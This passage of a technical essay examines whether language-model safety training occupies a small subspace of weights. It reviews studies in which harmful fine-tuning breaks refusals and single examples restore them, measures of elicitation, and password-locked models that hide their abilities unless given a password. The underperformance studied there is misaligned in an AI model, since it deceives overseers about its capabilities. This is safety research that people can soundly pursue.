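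Two controls replace the leading directions with random ones for comparison. Random-K draws k other directions at random from the alignment update's SVD, while Random takes its directions from a matrix of random numbers. The energy kept rose in proportion to k and was about the same for both updates and all three sets of directions. The changes from harmful training were therefore no more concentrated in the alignment update's leading directions than in the random ones.

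The directions did differ in their effect on behavior. In the table, "leading" means that Ponkshe and colleagues added only the part of the fine-tuning update that lies along the leading quarter of the alignment directions. Math is percent accuracy on GSM8K. Harm is the average rating, from 1 (least harmful) to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave to answers to harmful requests.

| Model | Math, before → after | Math, leading | Math, Random-K | Harm, before → after | Harm, leading | Harm, Random-K |
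|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47 → 61 | 53 | 50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 → 72 | 64 | 63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 → 81 | 74 | 75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 → 36 | 21 | 16 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 → 30 | 24 | 23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful training equally, so the model is generally sensitive to them. The results for the smallest Qwen model fit this conclusion well. The leading directions carried 43% of its math gain and 46% of its increase in harm, compared with 21% and 20% for Random-K.

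The two 7-billion-parameter models fit the pattern less well. In Llama 2, the leading directions carried 40% of the math gain and 36% of the increase in harm, while Random-K carried 30% and 10%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the leading directions carried none of the math gain and 32% of the increase in harm. This might mean that the leading directions matter more for safety than for math, but the table can't establish whether they do, because the math scores are rounded to whole points and one point is a tenth of Llama 2's entire gain.

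A quarter of the directions is also a large subspace, about 1,000 directions in a matrix 4,096 wide. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the leading 1%, or about 40 directions, Llama 2's harm score rose from 1.74 to just 1.81. Perin and colleagues restored refusals in the same base model with six directions per matrix. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Perin and colleagues kept part of the update that created the refusals, while Ponkshe and colleagues kept part of the update that broke them. Harmful training may break refusals along different directions from the ones that created them.

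### Removal, overlap and activations

Ponkshe and colleagues then trained the aligned models on data that was 80% math and 20% harmful, and tried to filter out the harm by removing the part of the update along the leading alignment directions. If safety had its own subspace, this should have reduced harm and preserved math ability. But harmfulness and math performance fell together, and removing the leading directions lowered math performance more than removing random ones did, without reducing harm any further. The main evidence for this is in their plots. The numbers in their tables appear to come from keeping the directions rather than removing them, because both scores approach those of the full update as the number of directions grows.

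So far they had looked only at directions from the alignment update, and safety might have used others. They therefore compared whole updates with each other. For updates A and B, they took the fewest leading directions that hold a chosen share of each update's energy. If these are the columns of Q_A and Q_B, with k_A and k_B columns, then

overlap = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / min(k_A, k_B)

with the same chance level as before, max(k_A, k_B)/d in d dimensions.

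Alignment training and harmful training change safety in opposite ways. If both worked through a safety subspace, their updates should have overlapped more with each other than either did with the update from math training. All the pairs overlapped more than chance, but the math and harmful updates overlapped most. The alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model.

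Finally, they recorded activations for 5,000 math prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections, then computed how much the activation subspaces overlapped at each layer. The subspaces for the two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the math subspace, so the researchers found no subspace specific to harmful prompts.

This last test could miss a small safety mechanism. Suppose two sets of prompts each span 100 directions and share 99 of them. Their overlap is 0.99, yet an unshared direction could decide whether the model refuses. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that adding or removing a single direction can control refusal in a given model. They dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace belongs to safety alone and survives further training.

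### How far the inference reaches

The alignment update doesn't isolate safety, because developers teach many things at that stage. It raised GSM8K accuracy from 21% to 47% in the smallest Qwen model and from 5% to 20% in Llama 2. An update that improves math this much should share directions with math training, even if its safety part is separate.

Ponkshe and colleagues anticipated this problem and also fine-tuned base models only on safe answers. The math update then overlapped with the safety update more than the harmful update did. But this training taught the models little safety, so the safety update's directions are weak evidence of where safety lies. Llama 2's harm score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's aligned version scores 1.74. Llama 3.2's fell from 4.13 to 3.41, compared with 2.80 for the aligned version.

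The datasets also differed in size. At 32 examples per step, one pass takes 625 steps for the math data and 125 for the harmful data. A longer run can produce a larger update that spreads over more directions, which affects both the overlap and its chance level. The weight-space comparison included only one useful task, math, so we don't know how much two ordinary tasks overlap. Safety would look ordinary if math and translation overlapped about as much as math and harmful training, and partly separate if they overlapped far more.

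Many of the differences in harm are small as well. On the five-point scale, the smallest Qwen model's score rose from 1.55 to 2.09 after harmful training and to 2.16 after the mixed training. Choosing one set of directions over another changes the score by a fraction of that amount, and the tables give no margins of error.

Ponkshe and colleagues also repeated the weight experiments on a Llama 3.2 model whose safety training used preference data (pairs of better and worse answers), and found the same pattern. In the smallest Qwen model, they applied the projections to ten layers, one at a time, and none separated safety from math. In two Qwen models, general knowledge scores stayed stable and refusals of harmless prompts stayed between about 3% and 6%, so neither lost ability nor over-refusal explains the results. For activations, they replaced the math prompts with harmless prompts from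 a refusal dataset and got similar results. These checks make it less likely that the finding depends on one training method or one layer. None of them equalizes the math and harmful datasets or adds a second ordinary task to the weight comparisons.

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tests whether different safety datasets lead to the same region of the model. It concludes that safety is unlikely to occupy either a separable subspace or a region that researchers can identify consistently. It also gives a reason to expect safety to be entangled with general ability, which is that a model can't refuse a harmful request without understanding it, and that understanding is part of its general ability.

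In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a subspace defense that did better than an earlier defense on both safety and usefulness. After math fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average harmful score was 3.6% with the new defense and 14.4% with the earlier one, and math accuracy was 28.0% and 26.0%, respectively. These results are hard to reconcile with the argument by Ponkshe and colleagues that filtering by subspace improves safety only by reducing usefulness proportionally, although a useful defense doesn't need directions that belong to safety alone.

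Safety might also be separable in a different representation of the model's activations. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. It argues that safety features are mixed with others in the raw activations but become separable in the longer list. Ponkshe and colleagues studied only linear subspaces of the raw weights and activations, so both findings could be right.

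Even conclusive evidence that safety shares its directions with other behaviors would not show how many coordinates are needed to change it, because a shared set of directions can be small or large. The experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues therefore challenge defenses that try to isolate safety, but not the claim that a few coordinates are enough to change it.

### A difference of degree

Even if every easily trained behavior turned out to be low-dimensional, the safety-specific view could still be right that safety traits have unusually few dimensions. Suppose refusal took 20 coordinates in a model with 7 billion weights, and every comparable behavior took at least 200. Refusal's count would be unremarkable by itself, since 200 is also tiny next to 7 billion. But refusal would still be unusually low-dimensional, because it took at most a tenth as many coordinates as any comparable behavior.

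Comparing published figures from different models can't establish a difference of that size. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trainable parameters as Llama models to reach equivalent performance, and that larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. A tenfold gap between the parameter count for refusal in Qwen and the count for arithmetic in Llama could therefore come from the choice of models alone.

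A fair comparison would measure refusal and an ordinary behavior in the same model, with the same training method, kind of adapter and threshold. Prasad and colleagues made a similar comparison of different ways of writing out math solutions. They trained Gemma-3 4B with 30 adapter sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and used enough steps for training accuracy to level off. Researchers could run the same sweep for refusal and an ordinary behavior, provided the sizes are close enough together to show whether the smallest adapter that meets the threshold differs between the two.

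## The case that prior knowledge, not safety, sets the size of the change

Zhang and colleagues restored refusals with one example, but their models had refused harmful requests until harmful training damaged them. A model that had never refused anything might have needed far more examples. According to the third explanation, this difference in prior knowledge sets the size of the change. Researchers call bringing out an existing behavior "elicitation" and adding a new one "teaching".

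Pretraining text contains both polite refusals and accounts of crimes, so a pretrained model can already produce either. Safety training would then make only a small change because it mostly has to select which one the model produces. If this is right, restoring an ordinary habit the model once had, such as answering in rhyme, should take as small a change as restoring refusals. Teaching a safety rule about unfamiliar material, such as a list of invented chemicals the model must not discuss, should take as large a change as teaching any other list of new facts.

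### Why selecting can be cheap

Many training methods reward good answers while penalizing movement away from the original model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the standard solution to this problem to show what selection involves:

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Here p₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training, q(y) is its probability afterwards, R(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies each answer's initial probability by a factor, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. If the model can only refuse or comply, the log odds of refusing rise by (R(refuse) − R(comply))/β.

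This means that selecting even a rare behavior takes a fairly small difference in reward. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 4.5% of the time, the overall refusal rate of the damaged Llama-3.1 model before its one-example repair. Raising this to 98.5%, the rate before the damage, requires the log odds of refusal to rise by 7.2. If the model had started by refusing once in a billion answers, they would have to rise by 24.9. Refusal would start out 45 million times rarer, but the required difference in reward would be only 3.4 times larger.

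In practice, a behavior that appears once in a billion answers would never turn up during reinforcement learning, so training could not reward it. Li and Liu therefore define elicitation in terms of accessible support, the set of behaviors that a model can produce within a realistic budget of sampling and search. Training that makes these behaviors more likely is elicitation, and training that brings new behaviors within reach is creation, their word for teaching. The definition needs a budget because language models give almost every text some tiny probability. The boundary between elicitation and creation therefore depends on the size of the budget. A behavior that appears once in 500 answers is probably out of reach for someone who samples ten and within reach for someone who samples 10,000.

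The formula describes probabilities, and a modest shift in probabilities could still require changing many weights, so researchers have to measure whether selection is also low-dimensional.

### How many parameters it takes to close the gap

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* makes this measurement by training a limited number of parameters and computing how much of the gap to full fine-tuning this recovers. If a model scores 40% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, a restricted update that reaches 60% recovers half of the gap. Measuring the gap is stricter than d90, which a score of 72% would meet while recovering only 80% of the gap.

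Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. These counts are upper bounds on the number needed. The parameters were chosen at random, whereas TinyLoRA takes its directions from the model's own weights, so a well-chosen basis can't explain the result. The pattern held across several task formats, domains and model families, including reasoning models.

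The share of the gap recovered follows a logistic curve as the number of parameters grows, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off, so the count a researcher reports depends on the threshold chosen. Suppose the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the count and passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000. It then reaches 75% at about 560 parameters and 90% at about 3,100. Two researchers studying the same task could report counts that differ by a factor of 100 because one used a threshold of 50% and the other used 95%.

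*Quantifying Elicitation* interprets each trainable parameter as a way to access knowledge already in the model. But the parameter counts fit the general view equally well, since it also predicts that training a few parameters greatly improves performance on most tasks. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need to compare behaviors a model already has with behaviors it lacks.

### Excess description length

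Comparing test scores before and after training isn't enough for this, because a model that has a hidden skill and a model that lacks the skill can start with the same score and finish with the same score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, look at what happens in between. They measure the loss on an example in bits, as −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A probability of 1/2 is a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 is a loss of 3 bits. Excess description length (EDL) is then

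EDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ − n × L_test

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model first trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Training can continue for more passes through the data, but the sum counts only the first encounter with each example.

Suppose each question in a task has eight possible answers, and an untrained model gives each answer a probability of 1/8. The table shows three invented training runs with five examples each.

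| What the training does | Loss on each example before training on it (bits) | Sum | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects a skill the model has | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| Teaches a skill the model lacks | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 13 | 1 | 13 − 5 = 8 |
| Trains on random answers | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 3 | 15 − 15 = 0 |

Runs that select an existing skill and runs that teach a new one both start at 3 bits and end at 1. Their EDLs differ because one example was enough to bring out the existing skill, while the new skill took longer to appear.

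Donoway and colleagues explain the formula by imagining two people with identical copies of a model. One sends the other the correct answers one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress each answer. Both train their copies on each answer before the next is sent. The total number of bits sent is the sum of the losses. Sending the same number of new answers with the finished model would still take n × L_test bits. The difference between these two totals is the information the model absorbed and can use on new examples.

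Random answers give an EDL near zero because no answer helps to predict the next. The model may memorize all five, but the answers to new questions remain as hard to predict as before. In contrast, intrinsic dimension, measured as d90, rose steeply when Li and colleagues shuffled the labels on handwritten digits. Memorizing random labels therefore has a high intrinsic dimension despite an EDL near zero, so a low EDL doesn't by itself imply a small change to the weights.

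EDL also helps explain how one example can have such a broad effect. If a model has eight candidate rules for a task, and each gives a different answer to the first question, the correct answer carries 3 bits and identifies the rule. Similarly, a damaged chat model may have two policies for harmful requests, refusing and complying, so a single refusal could settle which one it uses.

In a toy model from Donoway and colleagues, a task has K separate concepts, and the learner must see an example of each. EDL per example rises until about 1.79 × K examples, then falls as the examples become redundant. When training only elicits a skill, EDL per example falls from the start.

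Learning a format can hide these patterns. If the training answers all have the form "The answer is 12", a model quickly learns to predict the first three words, which lowers its loss even if its arithmetic hasn't improved. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. The problem is probably worse for refusals, because a sentence like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is mostly stock phrasing. A score averaged over the whole sentence would mostly measure whether the model has learned that phrasing, rather than whether it refuses the right requests.

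### Changing what the model knows beforehand

*Bits That Count* applies EDL to real language models and finds that elicitation requires orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example are enough to reach a large fraction of a model's best performance. None of the tasks it lists (arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning) is a safety task.

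Comparing familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones can't show that prior knowledge causes the difference, because the tasks may also differ in length, difficulty or format. A better test keeps the task the same and changes what the model knows beforehand. *Bits That Count* reports that controlled experiments causally link the EDL patterns to prior knowledge, and Donoway and colleagues describe one such experiment from a companion paper. The experimenters first taught models a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operators, and then trained them on the target task. The earlier training reduced the task's information threshold by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the EDL curve from the pattern for teaching to the pattern for elicitation.

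This is the best evidence for the third explanation, because the target task stayed the same while the model's prior knowledge changed. A comparison model that first learned an unrelated skill in the same format would make the evidence even stronger, since the preparatory training also gives the model practice reading and writing numbers.

But the number of parameters a task needs isn't necessarily proportional to the information it needs. Donoway and colleagues report that small adapters start to perform worse than full fine-tuning when they must learn more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation, or more than about 1 bit per parameter in teaching. At those rates, eliciting a skill with 100 bits would take 1,000 to 10,000 parameters, and teaching one with 10,000 bits would take about 10,000. Teaching would then need 100 times as much information but only about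 one to ten times as many parameters. Prior knowledge could therefore have a large effect on the number of bits needed and a much smaller one on the dimension of the update.

### The shortest program that solves the task

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, also measure what a model lacks, but by how much must be added to it. They do this to test the idea that language models learn nearly everything in pretraining and that later training only brings it to the surface. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with access to the model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or the weights of an adapter. Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so they tried many methods and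 reported the shortest programs they found, whose lengths are upper limits on the complexity.

Before any adaptation, the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2%. A program more than 270 times as long, at 151 kilobytes, raised it to 78.4%. Code makes up much of a program as short as the first one. When the method is a prompt with examples, the Python script alone takes 3,704 bits.

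This steep rise is compatible with the main objection to the elicitation view, that later training also teaches specific skills. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* gives the example of OpenMathInstruct 2, a math dataset. Models trained on it kept improving as the number of training instructions grew to 14.3 million. Training on one task can probably both select and teach, with selection producing a large early gain and teaching producing the rest.

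Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on math and 25 million bits to reach its best on instruction following. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to either score. This may be partly because post-training had included data for both tasks, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues also ran the comparison on translation and a language inference task.

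If refusal follows the same pattern, it should take little training to restore in a model that has already had safety training and much more to instill in one that hasn't. Two results described earlier are consistent with this. Training on one example restored refusals in damaged chat models, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues trained base models on a set of safe answers and the resulting models were much less safe than the developers' versions. But the two experiments used different data and measures of harm, so they are only suggestive.

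Program length also doesn't measure how much the weights change. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, which don't change the weights at all. Medium-length programs mostly contained training examples, and training on even a few examples can change every weight in the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't include a safety task, but they suggest using their measure to estimate how much easier a released model makes it to reach an unsafe capability.

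### Abilities hidden on purpose

In all of these studies, researchers have to infer what the model knew before training. They can avoid this by hiding an ability in the model themselves. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

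On tasks with long answers, such as writing code and solving competition math problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Demonstrations from one domain also usually unlocked the others, even when each domain had its own password. Similarly, in the one-example safety repair, a refusal about malware restored most refusals on other subjects. Narrow training can therefore have broad effects outside safety too.

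On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, unlocking took a few hundred examples, hundreds of times as many as some other tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that it took so many because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize. The number of examples is therefore an unreliable guide to prior knowledge, even when researchers know the hidden knowledge is present.

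Locked models may also be unusually easy to unlock because fine-tuning hid the ability only recently. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a toy task, locking some of them from the start. These took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning, which is still a small amount. But the experiments counted demonstrations rather than trainable coordinates, so they don't show that unlocking is low-dimensional. None of the hidden abilities was a safety trait. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that when fine-tuning undoes safety training, it isn't clear whether it elicits a hidden capability or reintroduces it.

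### Avoiding a circular argument

*Quantifying Elicitation* suggests that the number of trained parameters might help to distinguish elicitation from teaching. That could be useful for classifying tasks, but it would make the third explanation circular. If we conclude that a model already had a behavior because the update was small, we can't then explain the small update by saying the model already had the behavior. No result could count against this explanation, because we would classify any behavior that took a large update as taught. Classifying tasks by their EDL curves carries a similar risk if we want to explain why the tasks needed little information.

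The explanation becomes testable when evidence of prior knowledge comes from outside the training run it is meant to explain. The most reliable method is to plant the knowledge in the model beforehand, as the password and preparatory-lesson experiments do. For behaviors that nobody has planted, the simplest method is to sample many answers before training. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, did this with 800 medical terms and their catalog numbers, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each number 50 times and counted a fact as latent knowledge if at least one answer was correct. Then they fine-tuned the model on all 800 facts.

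The model took an average of 2.9 passes through the data to learn the latent facts and 11.4 to learn the others. The latent facts that it had already given correctly in at least 10% of samples took 1.0 pass, and the other latent facts took 3.4. Latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor after Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi controlled for how often the terms and numbers appear in the medical literature. So a sign of prior knowledge measured before training can predict how easily a model learns. But all the facts went into the same rank-64 adapter, so the experiment measured speed rather than the size of the update.

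Prompting can provide further evidence of what a model already knows. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, as long as the prompt doesn't effectively supply it. For refusal, one could ask a damaged model to act as a careful assistant that declines dangerous requests. If it then declines the right ones, it can still judge which requests are dangerous and has lost only the habit of using that judgment. If the prompt had to list the forbidden topics, it would be supplying much of the judgment.

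Researchers could also restrict the kind of update. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a LessWrong post, splits a model's weights into components and trains only the strength of a few of them. Fine-tuning can then amplify, suppress or invert existing circuits but can't add new ones. If refusals returned under this restriction, that would be evidence that the necessary circuits had survived the damage.

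Refusal may have been easy to restore in the one-example repair because the damaged models had not lost it completely. After harmful training, they still refused between 1.2% and 4.5% of the harmful test requests. They could have had a small chance of refusing many of the requests, or they could have refused a few extreme ones and had almost no chance of refusing the rest. Sampling 50 answers to each request before the repair would distinguish these cases and show whether refusal returned first on the requests that the models already refused occasionally.

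## Why current measurements of subspace size cannot be compared

Published figures for the size of a fine-tuning change range from 1 to about 200, with those for safety at the low end. Each figure measures something different, so the low figures for safety are not evidence that safety is unusually low-dimensional. The table includes four figures from experiments described earlier and one from *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which produced emergent misalignment by training a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice.

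| Figure | Source | Change | What the figure counts | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 | Aghajanyan and colleagues | Paraphrase task, RoBERTa-Large | Random coordinates, each of which moves every weight | 90% of the fully fine-tuned score |
| 13 | Morris and colleagues | Math word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Coordinates along directions taken from the model's weights | 91% accuracy, up from 76% |
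| Under 20 | Zhang and colleagues | Repair of refusals, 7–8B chat models | Singular directions kept in each weight matrix | Roughly the refusal rate before the damage |
| Rank 1 | Rao and colleagues | Emergent misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Width of the adapter | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
| 10 to 100 | *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* | Various ordinary tasks and models | Single parameters picked at random | Up to 50% of the gap recovered |

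### Converting the figures to a common unit

An adapter of rank r on a matrix with m inputs and n outputs has r(m + n) trainable numbers. In each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, rank-1 adapters have 22,528 trainable numbers for the four attention matrices and 67,584 for the three larger matrices that follow them. The total over 28 layers is 2,523,136, which *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) gives as 2.5 million. That is 616 times as many as the 4,096 in a rank-1 adapter on just one of the model's smallest matrices, which has 3,584 inputs and 512 outputs.

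An adapter with a higher rank can have fewer trainable parameters than one with a lower rank. The smallest version of TinyLoRA, the method behind the figure of 13, has rank 2 but only one trainable parameter.

The figure of 20 is harder to convert. If Zhang and colleagues corrected all seven kinds of matrix that they analyzed in Llama-2-7B, the 20 pieces of the safety gradient used per matrix contain about 50 million numbers. But they took all of these from the gradient and adjusted only two settings themselves, the number of pieces and the strength of the correction. One could therefore justify 50 million, 20 or 2 as the size of this correction.

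*Quantifying Elicitation* trains individual parameters, which is closer to training random coordinates than to training in a random subspace. Aghajanyan and colleagues point out that their method would amount to choosing which weights to train if its projection matrix contained only zeros and ones. But the two approaches may perform differently even with the same number of trained parameters.

Bits might serve as a common unit. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits, and 207 32-bit numbers take up 6,624. But these are storage sizes, and the trained numbers may carry less information than that. Donoway and colleagues' excess description length measures the useful information that training adds, whatever kind of coordinate stores it. Researchers could report it alongside the number of coordinates, but not instead of it, because the same information can take more or fewer parameters to store.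 For instance, Morris and colleagues found that 32-bit numbers gave better results than 16-bit ones even when the total number of bits was the same.

### Short examples have low-rank gradients

Zhang and colleagues inferred that safety is low-dimensional partly from the gradient of a safety example, whose energy lies mostly in a few directions. But the number of directions in a gradient depends on the length of the example. Suppose a weight matrix W receives a list xₜ at token position t and produces yₜ = xₜW. Let δₜ describe how the loss responds to small changes in yₜ. The gradient for W is then

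∂L/∂W = x₁ᵀδ₁ + x₂ᵀδ₂ + … + xₙᵀδₙ

The gradient of a weight matrix on one example is a sum of terms, one for each token. Each term is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank at most 1, and a sum of n terms has rank at most n. *Backward Lens* (2024) proves this limit, and *DAGER* (2024), a method for reconstructing text from its gradients, relies on it. An example with 40 tokens therefore produces a gradient of rank 40 or less in every weight matrix, whether or not the text contains a refusal.

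The limit guarantees some concentration of energy. Because singular values are sorted from largest to smallest, the top 20 of at most 40 must hold at least half of the energy. For a math solution of 400 tokens, the guaranteed share is only 5%. Real gradients are usually more concentrated than this, since different positions in a text often push the weights in similar directions. But comparing a short refusal with a long math solution still tends to make the safety subspace look smaller than it is.

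The measured size of a related gradient also depends on the number of tokens in the batch. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) studies the gradient for the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. In Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 components captured 70% of this gradient. Reconstructing 99.9% of it took more components as the batch grew, reaching 30,000 for a batch of 500,000 tokens.

The token limit makes the spectrum that Zhang and colleagues report hard to interpret. They define the safety gradient as the gradient of a single example, and their repair example has only 16 words. Its gradient should span far fewer than 1,000 directions, even with the formatting that surrounds a chat message. For Llama-2, however, the top 100 directions hold 95% of the energy and the top 1,000 hold 99%. The remaining 1% must come from a gradient computed over more than 1,000 tokens, unless it is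 numerical error, which would normally be far smaller.

Zhang and colleagues may have decomposed the average gradient of all 256 safety examples. If so, the token limit would have little effect, and finding 86% of the energy in 20 directions would be much more informative. The concentration could still come from the similar wording of the 256 refusals, which one model wrote, rather than from safety. Decomposing the gradient of a set of database queries could settle this, provided the queries matched the refusals in number, length and uniformity.

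The limit applies to a single gradient, and the finished update can have a higher rank. Each pass over an example starts from slightly different weights, so ten passes over 40 tokens could produce an update of rank 400. Adam, the most common optimizer, also rescales every entry of the gradient separately, which can raise the rank further. Comparisons of finished updates should therefore match the number of training steps as well as the number of tokens.

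### Directions that already contain the answer

Unlike a random basis, which contains no information about the task, an informed basis can contain the whole solution. Suppose we fine-tune a model on any task and record the change in every weight. We then return to the original model and train only a single number that multiplies the recorded change. Setting this number to 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, so every task has dimension 1 in a basis built this way. That includes memorizing random image labels, which took 190,000 random coordinates in experiments by Li and colleagues.

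Using the safety gradient causes a milder version of this problem, because the gradient doesn't contain the finished solution. It still points in the direction that most quickly improves the model's fit to a safety example, so refusal appears to need fewer dimensions than an equally demanding task measured along random directions.

The best remedy is to measure both tasks in the same random basis. If that takes too much computing, researchers could build each task's basis from its own gradient, using the same number of tokens for both. They could then swap the bases and try to restore refusals along the directions from the database-query gradient. If refusals return almost as easily as they do along the safety gradient's directions, those directions weren't essential.

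Even bases that contain no information about the task can give different counts. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured each task with purely random coordinates and again with some of the coordinates reserved for scaling the change in each layer. For the paraphrase task, RoBERTa-Large needed 322 coordinates in the first version and 207 in the second, while BERT-Large needed 2,493 and 1,037. The well-known figure of 200 comes from RoBERTa-Large's count of 207.

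A basis can also miss a solution that exists. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B barely improved when trained with up to four TinyLoRA parameters. But rank-32 LoRA adapters trained by Kulkarni and colleagues raised the accuracy of both models on GSM8K by about 19 points when the models always picked the most likely next word. The few directions that TinyLoRA drew apparently couldn't reach that improvement.

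Results depend on the random draw, so researchers should repeat each measurement with several draws. They should also save the directions, because fixing the random seed doesn't always reproduce them. Kulkarni and colleagues found that different models of graphics card can return singular vectors with opposite signs, which changes the subspace TinyLoRA searches. They fixed this by storing the vectors with each adapter.

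The choice of training example can also add information. Zhang and colleagues selected their repair example from 256 candidates, and identifying it takes log₂ 256 = 8 bits. That is far fewer than the 208 bits in TinyLoRA's 13 numbers. But *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from one example can bring out much of a model's performance, so 8 uncounted bits matter.

Selecting the safety example seems to have helped only moderately in this case, since refusals on the eleven specific topics still lowered the damaged Llama-2 model's attack success rate to 7.4% on average. But a selected safety example has an advantage over an unselected control example. Researchers could remove this advantage by drawing both examples at random and averaging over many draws, or by running the same search over 256 candidates for each task.

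### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

The training method can change the measured subspace size more than the choice of basis does. Morris and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. With 13 trainable parameters, supervised training scored 83% and reinforcement learning scored 91%. With 120 parameters, supervised training trailed by 11 points. They estimate that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

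They attribute the gap to how much information the model must absorb under each method. In supervised training, the model must learn to predict every word of a solution, and nothing in the data separates the reasoning from incidental phrasing. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only whether each of its answers is correct, which is at most one bit per answer. Three passes over 7,500 problems, with four answers to each problem per pass, therefore provide at most 90,000 bits. Incidental differences in wording tend to cancel out over many answers, while the features that make answers correct are reinforced repeatedly.

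The one-example repair used supervised training and the 13-parameter math result used reinforcement learning, so a difference between them could come from the task, the training method, or both. This mismatch biases the comparison against finding that safety is special, because refusal might need even fewer parameters under reinforcement learning. Using supervised training for both tasks would create the opposite bias if the refusals were nine words long and the math solutions two hundred, because a short refusal contains much less incidental phrasing to learn.

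A fair comparison would train both behaviors with both methods. For refusal, reinforcement learning could reward a model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. For supervised training, the model could write the target answers itself, with answer lengths matched across the two tasks. Morris and colleagues say that training on a model's own outputs may behave differently from training on solutions written elsewhere, so the answers for both tasks should come from the same source.

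### Learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each trainable number moves in one step, and its effect depends on the size of the adapter. Adam moves each number by roughly the learning rate η. In TinyLoRA, one step therefore changes the small matrix R, which sits between the frozen directions, by about

‖ΔR‖ ≈ η × r × √u

where r is the number of frozen directions per matrix and u is the number of trainable numbers. At a fixed learning rate, an adapter with 256 numbers changes R 16 times as fast as an adapter with one. If the experimenter chose the learning rate to suit large adapters, small ones will be undertrained and the task will seem to need more dimensions than it does.

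Researchers choose learning rates in different ways. Aghajanyan and colleagues tried four for every run in their main experiment. Morris and colleagues tried seven at each adapter size and kept the best average over three runs. Kulkarni and colleagues instead set the learning rate to η = 0.001/(r√u), where u is the number of trainable numbers, so that R changes equally fast at every size. With r = 2, this gives 0.0005 for one trainable number and about 0.00003 for 256.

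Retuning the learning rate for each adapter size gives every size a good chance to succeed, but the best of seven results will be partly luck. If more learning rates are tried on the safety task than on the control, the safety task's dimension will look too small. Using an equal update speed avoids this problem, although the chosen speed may suit one task better. The simplest solution is to try the same learning rates on both tasks and then repeat the best setting with new random seeds.

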